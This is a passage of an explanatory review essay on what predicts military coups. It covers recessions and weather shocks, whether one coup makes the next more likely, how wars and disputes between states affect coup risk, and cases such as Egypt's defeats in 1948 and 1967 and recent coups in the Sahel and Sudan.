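LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* covers 150 countries over four decades. Its strongest predictor was military influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. This helps identify countries at risk but is less useful for explaining coups, because an army that already shares power has often gained its share through an earlier coup. That comes close to the circularity that worried Belkin and Schofer.

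Together, these studies link coups to insecure property rights and politically powerful armies. They do not establish that a government that taxes and administers well is less likely to face a coup by its own officers than an equally rich government that does so badly.

### Recessions and other shocks

A recession can change coup risk within a year, while a country's relative wealth may barely move in a decade. Gassebner and colleagues set out a simple account of a plotter's choice that helps explain why the two might have different effects. The expected value of a coup is

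*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the benefit of success and *C* is the (negative) payoff of failure. A plotter acts if this is better than leaving things as they are. Poverty may raise *p*, because a poor government has fewer defenders, but it also lowers *B*, because there is less to take.

Suppose a plotter values a successful coup at 100, a failed one at −100 and doing nothing at zero (the numbers are invented). With a 45% chance of success, the expected value of a coup is −10, so he does not attempt one. A short recession makes the government unpopular and raises his chance to 55%. The expected value is now +10, so he acts. If the economy instead suffers a permanent loss that cuts the value of office to 70, the same 55% chance gives an expected value of −6.5, and he does not act.

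Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, found that in autocracies a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47% on average, so a 5% risk would become about 7.4%. The level of income had only a weak effect. Gassebner and colleagues found an effect of a similar order of magnitude. In their estimates, growth that was seven percentage points lower was associated with a coup risk about one percentage point higher over the following year.

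Other researchers, including Naunihal Singh, found no relationship between growth and coups. Studies disagree partly because nobody knows exactly how fast poor economies grow. Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, compared four widely used sets of growth figures and found correlations between them of only 0.49 to 0.78. With ordinary methods, the estimated effect of growth on coup attempts depended on which set he used, but it was always close to zero.

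Kim then used the weather to isolate short-lived economic shocks. Low rainfall and high temperatures reduce growth, especially where many people farm. Using an instrumental variable method, he predicted each country's growth from its rainfall and temperature, then tested whether the predicted growth was related to coup attempts. Coups do not affect the weather, so any relationship cannot be the result of coups affecting growth.

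Kim estimated that a fall in growth of six to eight percentage points raised the probability of a coup attempt by about 9 to 11 percentage points, far more than the ordinary estimate of 0.08 to 0.6 points. He also found that changes in growth caused by the price of oil, which tend to last much longer, had little effect on coups. This fits the idea that a lasting loss makes office less valuable to plotters.

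The direction of Kim's result is more believable than its size. An increase of 9 to 11 percentage points is about twice the average yearly risk in Belkin and Schofer's data. Better measurement probably does not explain an effect this large. If two sets of growth figures have independent errors and a correlation of 0.49, the errors should shrink the estimated effect by about half, so correcting them would double it. Kim's estimate grew at least fifteenfold. Errors shared by all four sets could explain some of the remaining increase. Weather shocks may also be unusually dangerous because they affect farmers and food prices.

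Kim's method assumes that weather affects coups only by changing growth, which may not hold. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, used rainfall to isolate changes in urban protest in 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. She found that protests linked to rainfall made coup attempts more likely. The two studies agree if drought causes protests by damaging the economy, and Kim himself found that part of growth's effect on coups runs through protest. But if rain also affects protest directly, for instance by keeping crowds at home, Kim's method wrongly attributes some coups to growth.

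Using weather to estimate how economic growth affects coup risk may also be less informative about recent coups. Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found that the link between rainfall and growth weakened after 2000 in the African data used to study civil conflict. When weather explains little of the variation in growth, these estimates become unreliable.

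### Slow growth after coups

In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tucker and Aya (2026) estimate that a coup reduces growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by a total of about five points over the following five years. They compared countries that had coups with a group weighted to resemble them. Economic sanctions explain much of the loss in many cases. Londregan and Poole had earlier found little effect on growth in data that ended in 1982.

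If the new estimate is right, measuring growth in the year before a coup does not fully rule out reverse causation. A country that had a coup in 2021 may grow slowly in 2022 because of it and have another in 2023. The slow growth would then appear to cause the second coup, even if both coups came from a divided army. Gassebner and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for past coups and the time since the last one, and growth still passed their test.

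### Fragile states and shocks

Most of the estimates above give the average effect of a recession across all the countries in the sample, so they don't show whether the same recession could be harmless in one country and dangerous in another. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), another IMF paper, examines how economic, political and security conditions changed in the run-up to coups, then uses machine learning to study how these short-term pressures interact with structural weaknesses. Machine learning can search for many interactions at once, including ones that a researcher might not think to include in a standard regression. However, the patterns it finds may help predict coups without being causes of them.

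In *State Fragility* (2025), the same researchers define a fragile state by how strongly its economic or political system responds to shocks. For example, if a recession raised coup risk from 6% to 12% in one country and from 0.5% to 0.6% in another, the first would be fragile in this sense, possibly because of poverty or bad government. Under this definition, low income could matter in a bad year even if it causes no coup in an ordinary one, which could help explain why studies that estimate the separate effect of income disagree.

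The definition brings back the circularity that Belkin and Schofer tried to avoid. If a state counts as fragile when shocks lead to coups, its fragility cannot explain those coups. Cebotari and colleagues respond by identifying fragility separately from the conditions that produce it, so researchers can test whether income, property rights or tax collection changes the effect of a recession on coup risk.

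## Does one coup make the next more likely?

Countries that have had one coup tend to have more. The coup trap is the claim that a coup itself raises the probability of further coups in the same country. The alternative explanation is that a lasting condition, such as poverty or a divided army, causes all of the coups, and that each would have happened even without the earlier ones. Preventing one coup also makes later ones less likely if the trap is real, but not if lasting conditions are the cause, since the country will be just as vulnerable the following year.

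### Two countries with the same record

Two hypothetical countries, Arvan and Belmar, each average about one coup every ten years. In Arvan the risk is always 10% a year, because officers from two hostile regions share control of the army. In Belmar the risk is normally 5% a year, but it rises to 20% for five years after any coup. If Arvan's government stops a plot before anyone acts, the chance of a coup in the next five years is still 41%. If Belmar's government does the same in normal times, the chance is 23%, compared with 67% if the coup had taken place.

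Belmar's coups will tend to come in bursts, but four coups in forty years are too few to distinguish a burst from chance. Researchers therefore pool data from many countries, which can make a trap appear where none exists. Suppose half of all countries have a constant 10% annual risk of a coup and the other half a constant 1% risk. Over 1,000 country-years in each group, there will be about 100 coups in the first and 10 in the second. Almost all the years that follow a coup belong to the riskier countries, so the risk in those years averages 9.2%, against 5.3% in other years. A recent coup therefore appears to raise the risk by about three-quarters, even though it has no effect in any country.

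Controlling for income and institutions removes some of this distortion. Comparing each country only with itself removes more, but it creates a bias in the opposite direction. If a country has had only one coup, every later year in its record is free of coups, so the coup appears to have made the country safer. The bias is worst in short records. Such a comparison also cannot rule out a condition that lasts ten years and then disappears, such as a feud between two generations of officers, which could produce a burst of coups even if no coup made the next more likely.

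Gassebner and colleagues found that past coups predicted new attempts when the researchers compared countries with their neighbours, but the link was not robust when they compared each country with itself over time. Lasting differences between countries could explain this result, but so could a real coup trap, in which one coup makes the next more likely, combined with the bias against finding one.

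### Estimates of the effect

Londregan and Poole, who named the "coup trap" in the title of their 1990 article, found that a coup made further coups in a country more likely, even after they accounted for the effects of poverty and coups on each other. Coups had little effect on growth in their data, so the added risk must have come mostly from something other than economic damage.

It is less clear how long the added risk lasts. Belkin and Schofer looked for coups in the previous ten years, the same period used in an earlier measure of regime vulnerability that they criticised, but researchers chose that period without estimating when the effect ends. The first year seems to be especially dangerous. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), quoted in Balaji's *Path Dependence Through Structural Constraints* (2025), found that coups make further coups more likely and that fewer than 70% of coup leaders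 were still in power a year later. Some of those who left may have handed power to a civilian government, so the second finding does not measure repeat coups.

Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, studied 18 Latin American countries over the twentieth century. They also found that recent coups raised a president's risk of overthrow, but the cycle ended once countries established open political competition. Where competition was closed, the risk started high and fell the longer a president stayed in office, while under open competition it was much lower on average and roughly constant.

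This finding weakens the idea that a country's past coups make further coups inevitable. It also suggests that limited political competition, which can last for decades, may explain part of what looks like an effect of past coups. However, causation may run the other way if politicians can open up competition only after the army has stopped intervening.

Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, extends the record to more than 320 coups between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which removed the president. Six countries escaped the trap, four through democracy and two through dictatorship. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and negotiated a return to elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships.

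Lehoucq's statistical model correctly predicted 80% of the successful coups. He also examined the cases in which it wrongly predicted that a president would fall, and found an "atmosphere of crisis", a widespread belief that the president would not last. Such a belief could help sustain a coup trap, because an officer who expects the president to fall has little reason to defend him.

### Precedent, institutions and rivals

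A successful coup shows other officers that coups can work and bring rewards. In January 1963, veterans of the French colonial army, angry about cuts in military spending, killed Togo's president, Sylvanus Olympio. The new government greatly increased the military budget, according to Balaji, and another coup followed in 1967. Soldiers outside the plot risk dismissal or arrest if they defend a losing president, so most will wait and then join the side they expect to win. Each successful coup makes them more likely to expect the next plotters to win.

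Coups in other countries seem to matter less. Naunihal Singh interviewed coup plotters and found that they thought mainly about conditions in their own country and did not consider foreign coups relevant to their plans.

Balaji contrasts Togo with Senegal, another former French colony with many ethnic groups and a separatist conflict, which has had no successful coup since independence in 1960. He argues that a country's first successful coup sets it on a different path. But the comparison also fits the explanation that some lasting advantage kept any coup in Senegal from succeeding, including Dia's attempt in 1962.

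Coups can also damage the institutions that might prevent the next one. Military rulers often suspend the constitution and dissolve the legislature, which leaves their opponents with no lawful way to remove them. African Arguments' *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix* covers 53 African countries from 1996 to 2024 and links each additional successful coup to a lower score on the World Bank's index of corruption control. The link remained after adjusting for the possibility that corrupt countries are more prone to coups. The index combines perceptions of corruption, so a lower score may partly reflect how outsiders view military governments. Still, if coups weaken the rule of law, they also weaken the property rights that Gassebner and colleagues linked to lower coup risk.

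Officers who were not part of a coup may fear the people who led it. In Nigeria, the officers who attempted a coup in January 1966 were mostly Igbo, from the south-east, and they killed the prime minister and several senior northern officers. That July, northern officers killed the new military ruler, General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, and took power. The January killings were a direct motive for the July coup, so this is one of the clearer cases of one coup leading to another, although the army was already ethnically divided before January.

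### The economic cost

Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, estimate that a successful coup leaves real income per head 10% to 12% lower after five years, with no sign of recovery by then. They attribute most of the loss to lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression.

They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in income in countries that had a coup with the change in countries that did not. Suppose that income per head in one country is $1,000 before a coup and $1,050 five years later. Over the same period, income per head in similar countries without a coup rises by 18%, from $1,500 to $1,770. At that rate, the first country's income would have reached $1,180. Its actual income is 11% lower, and they would attribute that gap to the coup. This requires assuming that, without the coup, income would have grown at the same rate in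 both groups, although the comparison countries can be richer to begin with.

That is a strong assumption, because coups tend to happen in countries that are already in trouble. The "doubly robust" version therefore gives more weight to comparison countries that resembled the coup countries beforehand, and also predicts how each country's income would have changed given its earlier characteristics. The estimate remains sound even if only one of these adjustments is right, but neither can correct for a crisis that the researchers did not measure.

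Tucker and Aya report that in countries that had coups, economic growth averaged 2.7% in the year before a coup and just over 1% in the year of the coup, compared with 4.0% in years well away from one. These economies were already slowing before the coups, and some would probably have kept slowing without them.

Blum and Gründler (2020), in *Political Stability and Economic Prosperity*, used coups in 180 countries to measure the effect of political instability and found that it reduced growth by two to three percentage points. An older study that Tucker and Aya cite put the effect below half a point. Tucker and Aya themselves estimate a loss of about five points of growth over five years, roughly half of what Grier and colleagues found. Their estimate may be smaller partly because just over half of the 308 coups they study failed, and they find tentative evidence that successful coups do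 more damage.

Lower income alone would explain little of the coup trap, even with the largest of these losses. In Belkin and Schofer's model, an 11% fall in income raises the odds of a coup by about 5%, so a yearly risk of 5% would rise to 5.2%. The stronger relationship that The Globalist reported would raise it to between 5.4% and 6.1%. Slower growth might matter more in the short run. By Gassebner and colleagues' estimate, the 2.3 points of growth lost in the year of a coup would add about a third of a percentage point to the risk over the following year. Kim's much larger but less believable estimate implies an increase of about three points. Economic loss probably adds to the trap, but if one coup greatly raises the risk of another, most of that increase must come from other causes.

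### Leaders who take power by force

Some coups seem to make the next ruler safer. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, collected data on 773 people who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. They excluded 93 placeholders and compared how the rest gained and lost power.

They argue that potential challengers cannot easily tell which dictators have strong support, because all dictators claim to have it. A leader who has just overthrown an entire regime has shown that his supporters will take risks for him and can win, whereas one who replaced a colleague within the ruling group has shown only that the group is divided.

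For each year a leader was in office, Sudduth and Bell estimated the relative likelihood of six outcomes, including staying in power, resigning, and being removed by different kinds of opponent. Leaders who had replaced the whole regime, by coup, rebellion or popular uprising, were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who took power irregularly within an existing regime. In the first year after a regime-changing coup, the new leader's odds of being overthrown by outsiders rather than staying in office were about a sixth of those for a leader who took over by the regime's normal procedures. This advantage disappeared after about six to eight years.

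This protection applies to removal by regime-changing coup, rebellion or mass protest, but Sudduth and Bell found no such protection against reshuffling coups, which members of the ruling group carry out. Reshuffling coups removed 83 of the leaders in their data, and regime-changing coups removed 66. A general who overthrows a government may therefore be at greater risk from the officers who helped him than from his enemies.

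This finding is partly compatible with the coup trap. Sudduth and Bell study which leaders lost office, so a ruler who defeats three coup attempts counts as a survivor, even though his country has had three more attempts. They also compare dictators with other dictators, whereas many studies of the trap include stable democracies. However, their results count against a simple version of the trap in which every successful coup makes every kind of coup more likely.

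Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, finds that coup leaders faced a much higher risk of removal than incumbents who unlawfully extended their time in office. But an incumbent who can change the rules to stay on has usually gained firm control already, so some of the difference probably reflects how strong each group was at the start.

### After a failed coup

A failed coup can make another less likely by exposing the plotters, or more likely by exposing the ruler's weakness. Dictators who survive an attempt tend to take personal control of appointments and decisions from colleagues who might have restrained them. Governments may also disband the unit responsible. In September 2015, Burkina Faso's presidential guard seized power for about a week before the army forced it to give up, and the restored government disbanded the guard. Other parts of the army carried out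 the country's next coup more than six years later.

A coup attempt can also kill the ruler but fail to take power, as in Nigeria in 1976, when the surviving members of the junta chose General Olusegun Obasanjo to replace its murdered head. Sudduth and Bell found that the odds of being overthrown by outsiders early in their rule were about four times as high for leaders chosen in emergencies as for leaders who took over in the normal way. Their emergency category also includes successors chosen after assassinations or during mass protests, so the finding does not isolate the effect of failed coups. Obasanjo stayed until 1979, when he handed power to an elected government.

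It is hard to measure whether a failed coup itself changes the risk of later coups, because attempts happen mostly where the risk was already high. Comparing failed coups with successful ones avoids part of this problem. Economists have used the same approach for assassinations, where a bullet often hits or misses by luck. But a coup's success depends partly on the strength of the plot, so countries where coups failed probably already differed from those where they succeeded.

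### Mali, Burkina Faso and Sudan

Mali had successful coups in August 2020 and May 2021, and Burkina Faso had them in January and September 2022. Sudan had a failed attempt in September 2021 and a successful coup about five weeks later. These clusters fit the coup trap, but the details of each make them weaker evidence for it than the dates alone suggest.

Colonel Assimi Goïta led both coups in Mali. In the second, he removed the interim president and prime minister after they dropped two of his fellow officers from the cabinet. The second coup depended on the first, but it was more a continuation of it than a new challenge. In Burkina Faso, Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba, the leader of his own junta. Both men justified their coups by citing the government's failure to defeat jihadist insurgents, so the continuing war may have contributed to both. Damiba's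 fall fits Sudduth and Bell's finding that a leader who has overthrown a regime remains at risk from his own side.

Sudan's two attempts came from different groups. The government blamed the first on supporters of Omar al-Bashir, the president the army removed in 2019. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led the second. He already chaired the council that served as collective head of state, and he used the coup to remove his civilian partners. The second attempt therefore resembled a self-coup, and the first, failed attempt may have done little to cause it.

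Chance could also produce much of this clustering. Between January 2020 and July 2023, 13 known attempts took place in nine countries, and four of these countries, including Niger, had two each. If no coup affected another and the 13 attempts had fallen at random on 20 equally vulnerable countries, an average of nearly three countries would have had at least two attempts. The timing is only slightly stronger evidence that one coup leads to another. In three of the four countries, the two attempts were less than ten months apart. If the dates had been random within the full period, each pair would have had about a 40% chance of being that close, and the chance of at least three such pairs would have been about one in five.

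## Does fighting or losing a war against another state raise coup risk?

Ongoing wars between states appear to make coups less likely. A war fought some years earlier makes little difference on average. Defeat probably endangers leaders, but the main studies of defeated leaders group coups with other ways of losing office, so they do not show how much of the danger comes from coups. A study that uses a single variable for "war" combines ongoing wars, past wars and defeats, whose effects may cancel out.

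### While the war lasts

Finer listed civilian dependence on the army in wartime as one of the opportunities for a coup, which suggests that war should raise coup risk. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) argue instead that a war, especially a long one, removes many of the ways elites can plot and carry out coups.

War could make coups harder to organize. Plotters need troops near the seat of government, but war sends many units to the front. They need to trust one another, but casualties and transfers break up groups of officers who have served together for years. They must also persuade other officers to risk fighting inside the army while a foreign enemy is ready to take advantage. A war of a few weeks may end before these obstacles become serious, so a long war should protect a ruler more than a short one.

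Talmadge and Piplani tested their argument with event history models, which estimate how conditions such as war speed up or delay an event. The models estimate the hazard, meaning the rate at which coups occur among countries that have gone without one up to that point. In a common version,

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*bx*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard in peacetime, which may change with the time since the last coup, and *x* equals 1 during a war and 0 otherwise. The term e^*b* is the hazard ratio. If it were 0.5, coups would happen half as often in wartime as in peacetime. A country with a yearly risk of 5% in peacetime would then have a yearly risk of about 2.5%, and its chance of at least one attempt during a four-year war would be about 10% instead of 19%.

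Talmadge and Piplani found that coup risk declined during enduring interstate conflicts and found no evidence that war increased it. The second result is weaker than it sounds because interstate wars and coups are both rare. Suppose a dataset contains 150 country-years of interstate war. If the coup risk is 5% a year and war has no effect, seven or eight of those country-years should include a coup. If only four did, war would seem to have nearly halved the risk, but chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in eight.

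Long wars may also look safer than they are because coups remove the more vulnerable governments from them. Suppose half of the governments that go to war face a constant 20% yearly risk of a coup and the other half a constant 2%, and that every coup succeeds and ends the war. The average risk is 11% in the first year. After three years, just over half of the vulnerable governments are still fighting, compared with 94% of the secure ones, so the average risk among those left has fallen to about 8%, even though no government has become safer. Controlling for institutions and past coups would remove some of this distortion, but only to the extent that they identify the vulnerable governments.

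A long war can also create new ways for a government to be overthrown. Belkin and Schofer cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's account of Russia, where defeats and economic chaos led soldiers in Petrograd, then the capital, to mutiny in March 1917. The mutiny helped bring down the tsar before the First World War ended. Many civilians were also in revolt, so this was more a revolution than a coup. But war does not always empty the capital of troops, since Petrograd was full of reservists waiting to go to the front.

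The protective effect seems specific to wars between states. *The Causes and Outcomes of Coup during Civil War* finds that the risk of a coup attempt rises in civil wars.

### Disputes short of war

Militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, are much more common than wars, so they provide more evidence. In *External threats and political survival*, Arbatli and Arbatli (2016) studied disputes from 1960 to 2000 and found that a country involved in one was about 60% less likely to experience a coup attempt in the following year.

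This is a large effect for research on coups. A dispute would lower the same 5% risk by three percentage points, while Galetovic and Sanhueza estimate that a recession in an autocracy would raise it by a little over two. The association also held when Arbatli and Arbatli compared each country only with itself at other times, so a lasting difference between countries, such as a well-disciplined army, cannot explain the whole result. In Gassebner and colleagues' study, the associations of past coups and income with coup risk did not hold under this kind of test.

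Arbatli and Arbatli also compared militarised disputes with disputes in which the country did not use or threaten force, and found that mainly the militarised ones were associated with fewer coup attempts. Militarised disputes might reduce coup attempts by rallying people behind the ruler, so that officers expect less support for a coup, or by occupying the army and moving it away from the capital. The comparison gives some support to the second explanation, because non-militarised disputes can also stir up patriotic feeling and so should protect rulers to some extent if only the rally mattered. It is not conclusive, because people probably rally more strongly when they expect fighting.

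It is also unclear how long the protection lasts, because Arbatli and Arbatli's main estimate covers only the year after a dispute. The dispute may just postpone a coup, since the ruler could face the same officers once they return to barracks.

### Threats that do not go away

Kim (2018), in *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups*, found that wars and militarised conflicts lowered the likelihood of coups, while a chronically threatening environment, such as decades beside a hostile neighbour with little fighting, raised it. He argues that earlier researchers disagreed about external threats partly because they did not separate the two.

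Both results make sense if coup risk depends on how strong the army is and what it is doing. A state with a dangerous neighbour needs a large army even in peacetime, and the officers it depends on for defence can demand a say in how it is governed. In wartime the same officers are busy fighting, so a ruler may be in more danger during the tense years between wars than during the wars.

Graham (2020), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, describes a "guardianship dilemma" for rulers. A stronger army protects better against foreign enemies but is also better able to overthrow the government. A ruler who weakens the army to prevent a coup leaves the state more exposed to attack. Graham argues that militarily weak states can become caught in a cycle of coups and conflict.

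Chronic threats may also raise coup risk by bringing soldiers to power. Kim's *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (2018) found that rule by the military as an institution is more likely to emerge and exist in states that face threats to their territory. Military governments are in turn more prone to coups. In Belkin and Schofer's full model, the odds of a coup were more than six times as high under a military or partly military government as under an otherwise similar civilian one. A threat from a neighbour could therefore lead to coups decades after it first brought the army into politics.

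This makes it harder to compare countries that fight with countries that do not. States in dangerous regions fight more and have more powerful armies, so a simple comparison could show more coups in countries that fight often, even if each war temporarily lowered the risk. For the same reason, a study that counts tension as conflict could contradict one that counts only fighting.

### Wars in the past ten years

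Belkin and Schofer judged the statistical evidence that "participation in war/military defeat" causes coups to be good. They gave this rating to only three other causes, which became the components of their index. They left war out because it was not purely structural, and because many countries that stay out of wars are still at high risk of a coup. They rated the evidence on external threats as poor.

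In Belkin and Schofer's own statistical model, however, a war in the previous ten years made almost no difference to coup risk. In the version that also accounted for recent coups, the coefficient for recent war was 0.019, which means a recent war raised the odds of a coup by about 2%, enough to move a yearly risk of 5% to 5.1%. They tried several measures of recent war from different data sources, and all gave similar results.

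The rating and the estimate can both be right, because the rating also covers defeat, while the variable does not distinguish countries that won a war from those that lost. The variable also combines the years of fighting with the years that followed. If fighting lowers coup risk and defeat later raises it, the average effect over ten years could be close to zero.

Suppose the usual risk of a coup is 5% a year, and each war lasts two years, during which the risk is 2.5% a year. Over the next eight years, the risk returns to 5% in countries that won but rises to 6.25% in countries that lost. If half the countries won and half lost, the average over the ten years is exactly 5%. The variable would then show no effect, even though coups were half as common as usual during the fighting and a quarter more common than usual after defeat.

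Controlling for domestic unrest, like controlling for poverty, could hide part of the effect if lost wars lead to riots, which then lead to coups. Belkin and Schofer's result is therefore good evidence against a large, lasting rise in coup risk after wars in general, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing one.

### What happens to leaders who lose

Most statistical research on defeat is about how long leaders stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, in *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995), found that defeat and heavy losses made leaders in all kinds of regimes more likely to lose office. Long experience in power protected authoritarian leaders from the political danger of war more than it protected democratic leaders. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), found that the result of a war affected how long leaders stayed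 in power more in non-democracies than in democracies.

These articles measure loss of office by any route, including elections, and this affects comparisons between regime types. In an invented example, democratic leaders have a 25% chance of losing office in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in the year after a defeat, while autocrats have chances of 8% and 20%. Defeated democrats are more likely to lose office than defeated autocrats, but defeat raises the risk by 12 percentage points for autocrats and only 5 for democrats. A reader who confuses the two comparisons could draw the wrong conclusion about which leaders defeat threatens more.

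Chiozza and Goemans come closer to studying coups in *Leaders and International Conflict*. They separated regular loss of office, after which a leader can expect a safe retirement, from forcible removal, after which he can expect death, exile or prison. They estimated how victory, defeat and a draw affected the risk of each, in both wars and lesser international crises. They also recorded whether the leader had started the conflict, been its target or inherited it from a predecessor, since people may blame a leader less for losing a war he did not begin. They ran separate tests for autocracies, mixed regimes, parliamentary democracies and presidential democracies.

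Forcible removal includes coups, but also cases where rebels drive a leader from the capital, even if his army fought for him to the end. The measure also leaves out failed coups. Chiozza and Goemans's method can therefore show whether defeat makes forcible removal more likely, but not how often officers attempt coups.

Winning seems to be very safe in some circumstances. Chiozza and Goemans found no leader who won a war, presided over economic growth and was then forcibly removed. This created a statistical problem, because an ordinary model would estimate that victory in those circumstances gives infinite protection. They therefore used a method that penalises extreme estimates. Instead of choosing the coefficient that best fits the data, it maximises

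ln *L* − ½θω²

where *L* measures how well the model fits, ω is the coefficient in question, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is a large but finite effect. It still rests on a small number of victorious leaders, and other victories may bring dangers of their own. Belkin and Schofer note that Saddam Hussein of Iraq executed generals who had succeeded in combat, to stop them using their popularity against him.

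Chiozza and Goemans's method also assumes that the risk of forcible removal is independent of the risk of leaving by regular means. This is doubtful after a defeat, because a leader who expects his generals to overthrow him may resign first and so leave by regular means. General Galtieri in Argentina and General Yahya Khan in Pakistan both resigned under pressure from fellow officers after losing a war.

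The researchers tested the assumption by checking whether their estimates changed when they removed one of the possible outcomes. The results supported it for all leaders together. For democracies, and for some comparisons involving autocracies and mixed regimes, one of their two kinds of test rejected the assumption and the other did not. The kind that rejected it divides the data at random and can give a different answer each time, so the rejections do not show that the assumption is wrong, but they are a reason for caution about differences between regimes.

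They found no sign that the effect of defeat on forcible removal changed with a leader's time in office, even among autocrats. This fits poorly with Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson's finding that experience protects authoritarian leaders. But Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson measured all losses of office, not just forcible ones. Few autocrats lost both a war and their office by force, so the test could also easily miss a real change.

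No large study appears to have tested defeat in an interstate war directly against coup attempts. Such a study would have to separate winners from losers, include failed attempts, and follow each country for several years after the war. It would also help to know the plotters' identities, targets and motives, which *The International Determinants of Military Coup Behavior* (Arbatli and Arbatli) lists among the main gaps in the data.

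### When defeat discredits the army

Most arguments that defeat causes coups depend on soldiers blaming the government. If the public and the soldiers themselves blame the army instead, it is in a poor position to take power. *Crises and Crisis Generations*, a dissertation on military participation in politics, finds that armies withdraw from government faster after international crises that end in defeat or stalemate.

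The dissertation's main example is China, which fought the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 to a stalemate. The war led to an immediate effort to make the army more professional and less political. A second wave came in the 1980s, when large numbers of officers left governing bodies. The dissertation argues that this withdrawal was possible because men who had been junior officers in Korea had by then risen to senior positions.

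An army can give up its cabinet seats and still overthrow a president, so withdrawal from government does not necessarily mean a lower risk of coups. Still, the finding gives a reason to expect defeat to have different effects in different regimes. Officers can blame a defeat on civilians who led the war, but not when generals ruled, as in Argentina in 1982. The effects may also be slow. The change in China took three decades, which is too long for Belkin and Schofer's ten-year variable to detect.

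### Egypt's two defeats

Egypt lost wars to Israel in 1948–49 and in 1967. A coup followed the first defeat but not the second. Some differences that would complicate a comparison between two countries are smaller here because both cases come from Egypt, although the country had changed a great deal by 1967.

King Farouk sent the Egyptian army into Palestine in May 1948, and Egypt signed an armistice in February 1949. Many officers believed the king and his ministers had sent them to fight unprepared and with faulty weapons. One of them was Gamal Abdel Nasser, whose unit had been under siege for months. He and other officers then organised in secret and overthrew the king on 23 July 1952.

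The coup came nearly three and a half years after the armistice, and after several other crises. British troops killed dozens of Egyptian police in January 1952, crowds burned much of central Cairo the next day, and the king went through several governments in six months. He also quarrelled with officers over who should run their club. In Belkin and Schofer's terms, the defeat was a structural cause, because it weakened the regime's legitimacy for years, and the crises of 1952 were triggers. No one can know whether the officers would have acted without the defeat.

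In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force and captured the Sinai Peninsula in six days. Nasser, now president, was at least as involved in the decisions that led to this war as Farouk had been in 1948. He announced his resignation on 9 June but withdrew it the next day, after huge crowds demanded that he stay. He removed the army's commander, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, and many other senior officers. Amer's supporters planned to restore him to his command, but the government arrested him and others that August, before they acted. Nasser remained president until he died in 1970.

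Nasser had more public support than Farouk, and he could place much of the blame for the defeat on the army's high command, so the people best placed to overthrow him were also the most discredited. Farouk's most dangerous opponents, by contrast, were junior officers who could say they had fought well for a government that had failed them.

Counting coup attempts only in the year after each defeat would give none and make defeat look harmless. A five-year window would give one coup after two defeats, and including plots would add Amer's. A study of leaders' survival would show that one of the two leaders lost office. All of these descriptions are accurate, but they would lead to different estimates of the danger of losing a war.

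### Rulers who fight because they fear a coup

Rulers often choose whether to fight, and their fear of a coup can affect that choice. In Shakespeare's *Henry IV*, the dying king, who had seized the throne, advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels". Political scientists call this diversion, meaning the use of force abroad for political purposes at home.

In *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, Powell (2014) argues that researchers have focused too much on leaders who fear elections, especially American presidents, and too little on those who fear their own officers. Using global data from 1962 to 2000, he found that regimes more vulnerable to a coup started disputes for diversionary purposes. He also cites an earlier finding by Miller and Elgün that a higher coup risk made leaders more likely to start militarised disputes.

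Powell argues that a foreign dispute is only one way to prevent a coup. A ruler who has set up rival armed forces to check the army has less need of a dispute and is less able to win one, because divided forces fight badly together. As expected, he found that vulnerable regimes were less likely to start disputes when they had stronger coup-proofing of this kind.

Military spending affected the use of force differently in autocracies and democracies. An autocrat who fears a coup can give the money to officers as allowances, which buys their loyalty without making the army much better at fighting, so he has less reason to start a dispute. A democratic government has to account for its budget, so it spends more of it on defence. Powell found that democracies at risk of a coup were particularly likely to use force when their armies were well funded.

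Pickering and Kisangani, whose work Powell discusses, predicted that single-party governments would be more likely than other autocracies to use force abroad during an economic crisis, because they have the most supporters to pay. They did not find robust support for this. Powell suggests that the party usually has firm control of the army, so these governments have little to fear from it and don't need a diversion.

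Lai and Slater found that military governments were more likely to use force than other autocracies. They attributed this to these governments' weak political institutions, which leave them few other ways to deal with dissent. Kim's explanation, in his second article, is that military governments tend to exist in more dangerous places. If he is right, some apparently diversionary conflicts were responses to real threats, and their timing had little to do with the ruler's fear of a coup.

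A ruler who doubts his generals' loyalty may avoid war because it can give them larger forces and more prestige. Other states may also see the danger of war and avoid provoking him. Mitchell and Prins, whom Powell also cites, argue that potential targets can do this more easily when the ruler leads a democracy, because democratic politics are easier to observe from outside.

Rulers' choices about whether to start disputes affect estimates of how war changes coup risk. Suppose that rulers who fear a coup are the ones who start disputes. Without a dispute, their risk would be 8% a year, compared with 4% for other rulers. If a dispute halves their risk to 4%, a simple comparison would show no difference between countries with and without disputes, even though the disputes reduced the risk. If vulnerable rulers instead avoid disputes, the comparison exaggerates the protection, because countries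 in disputes would have had fewer coups anyway.

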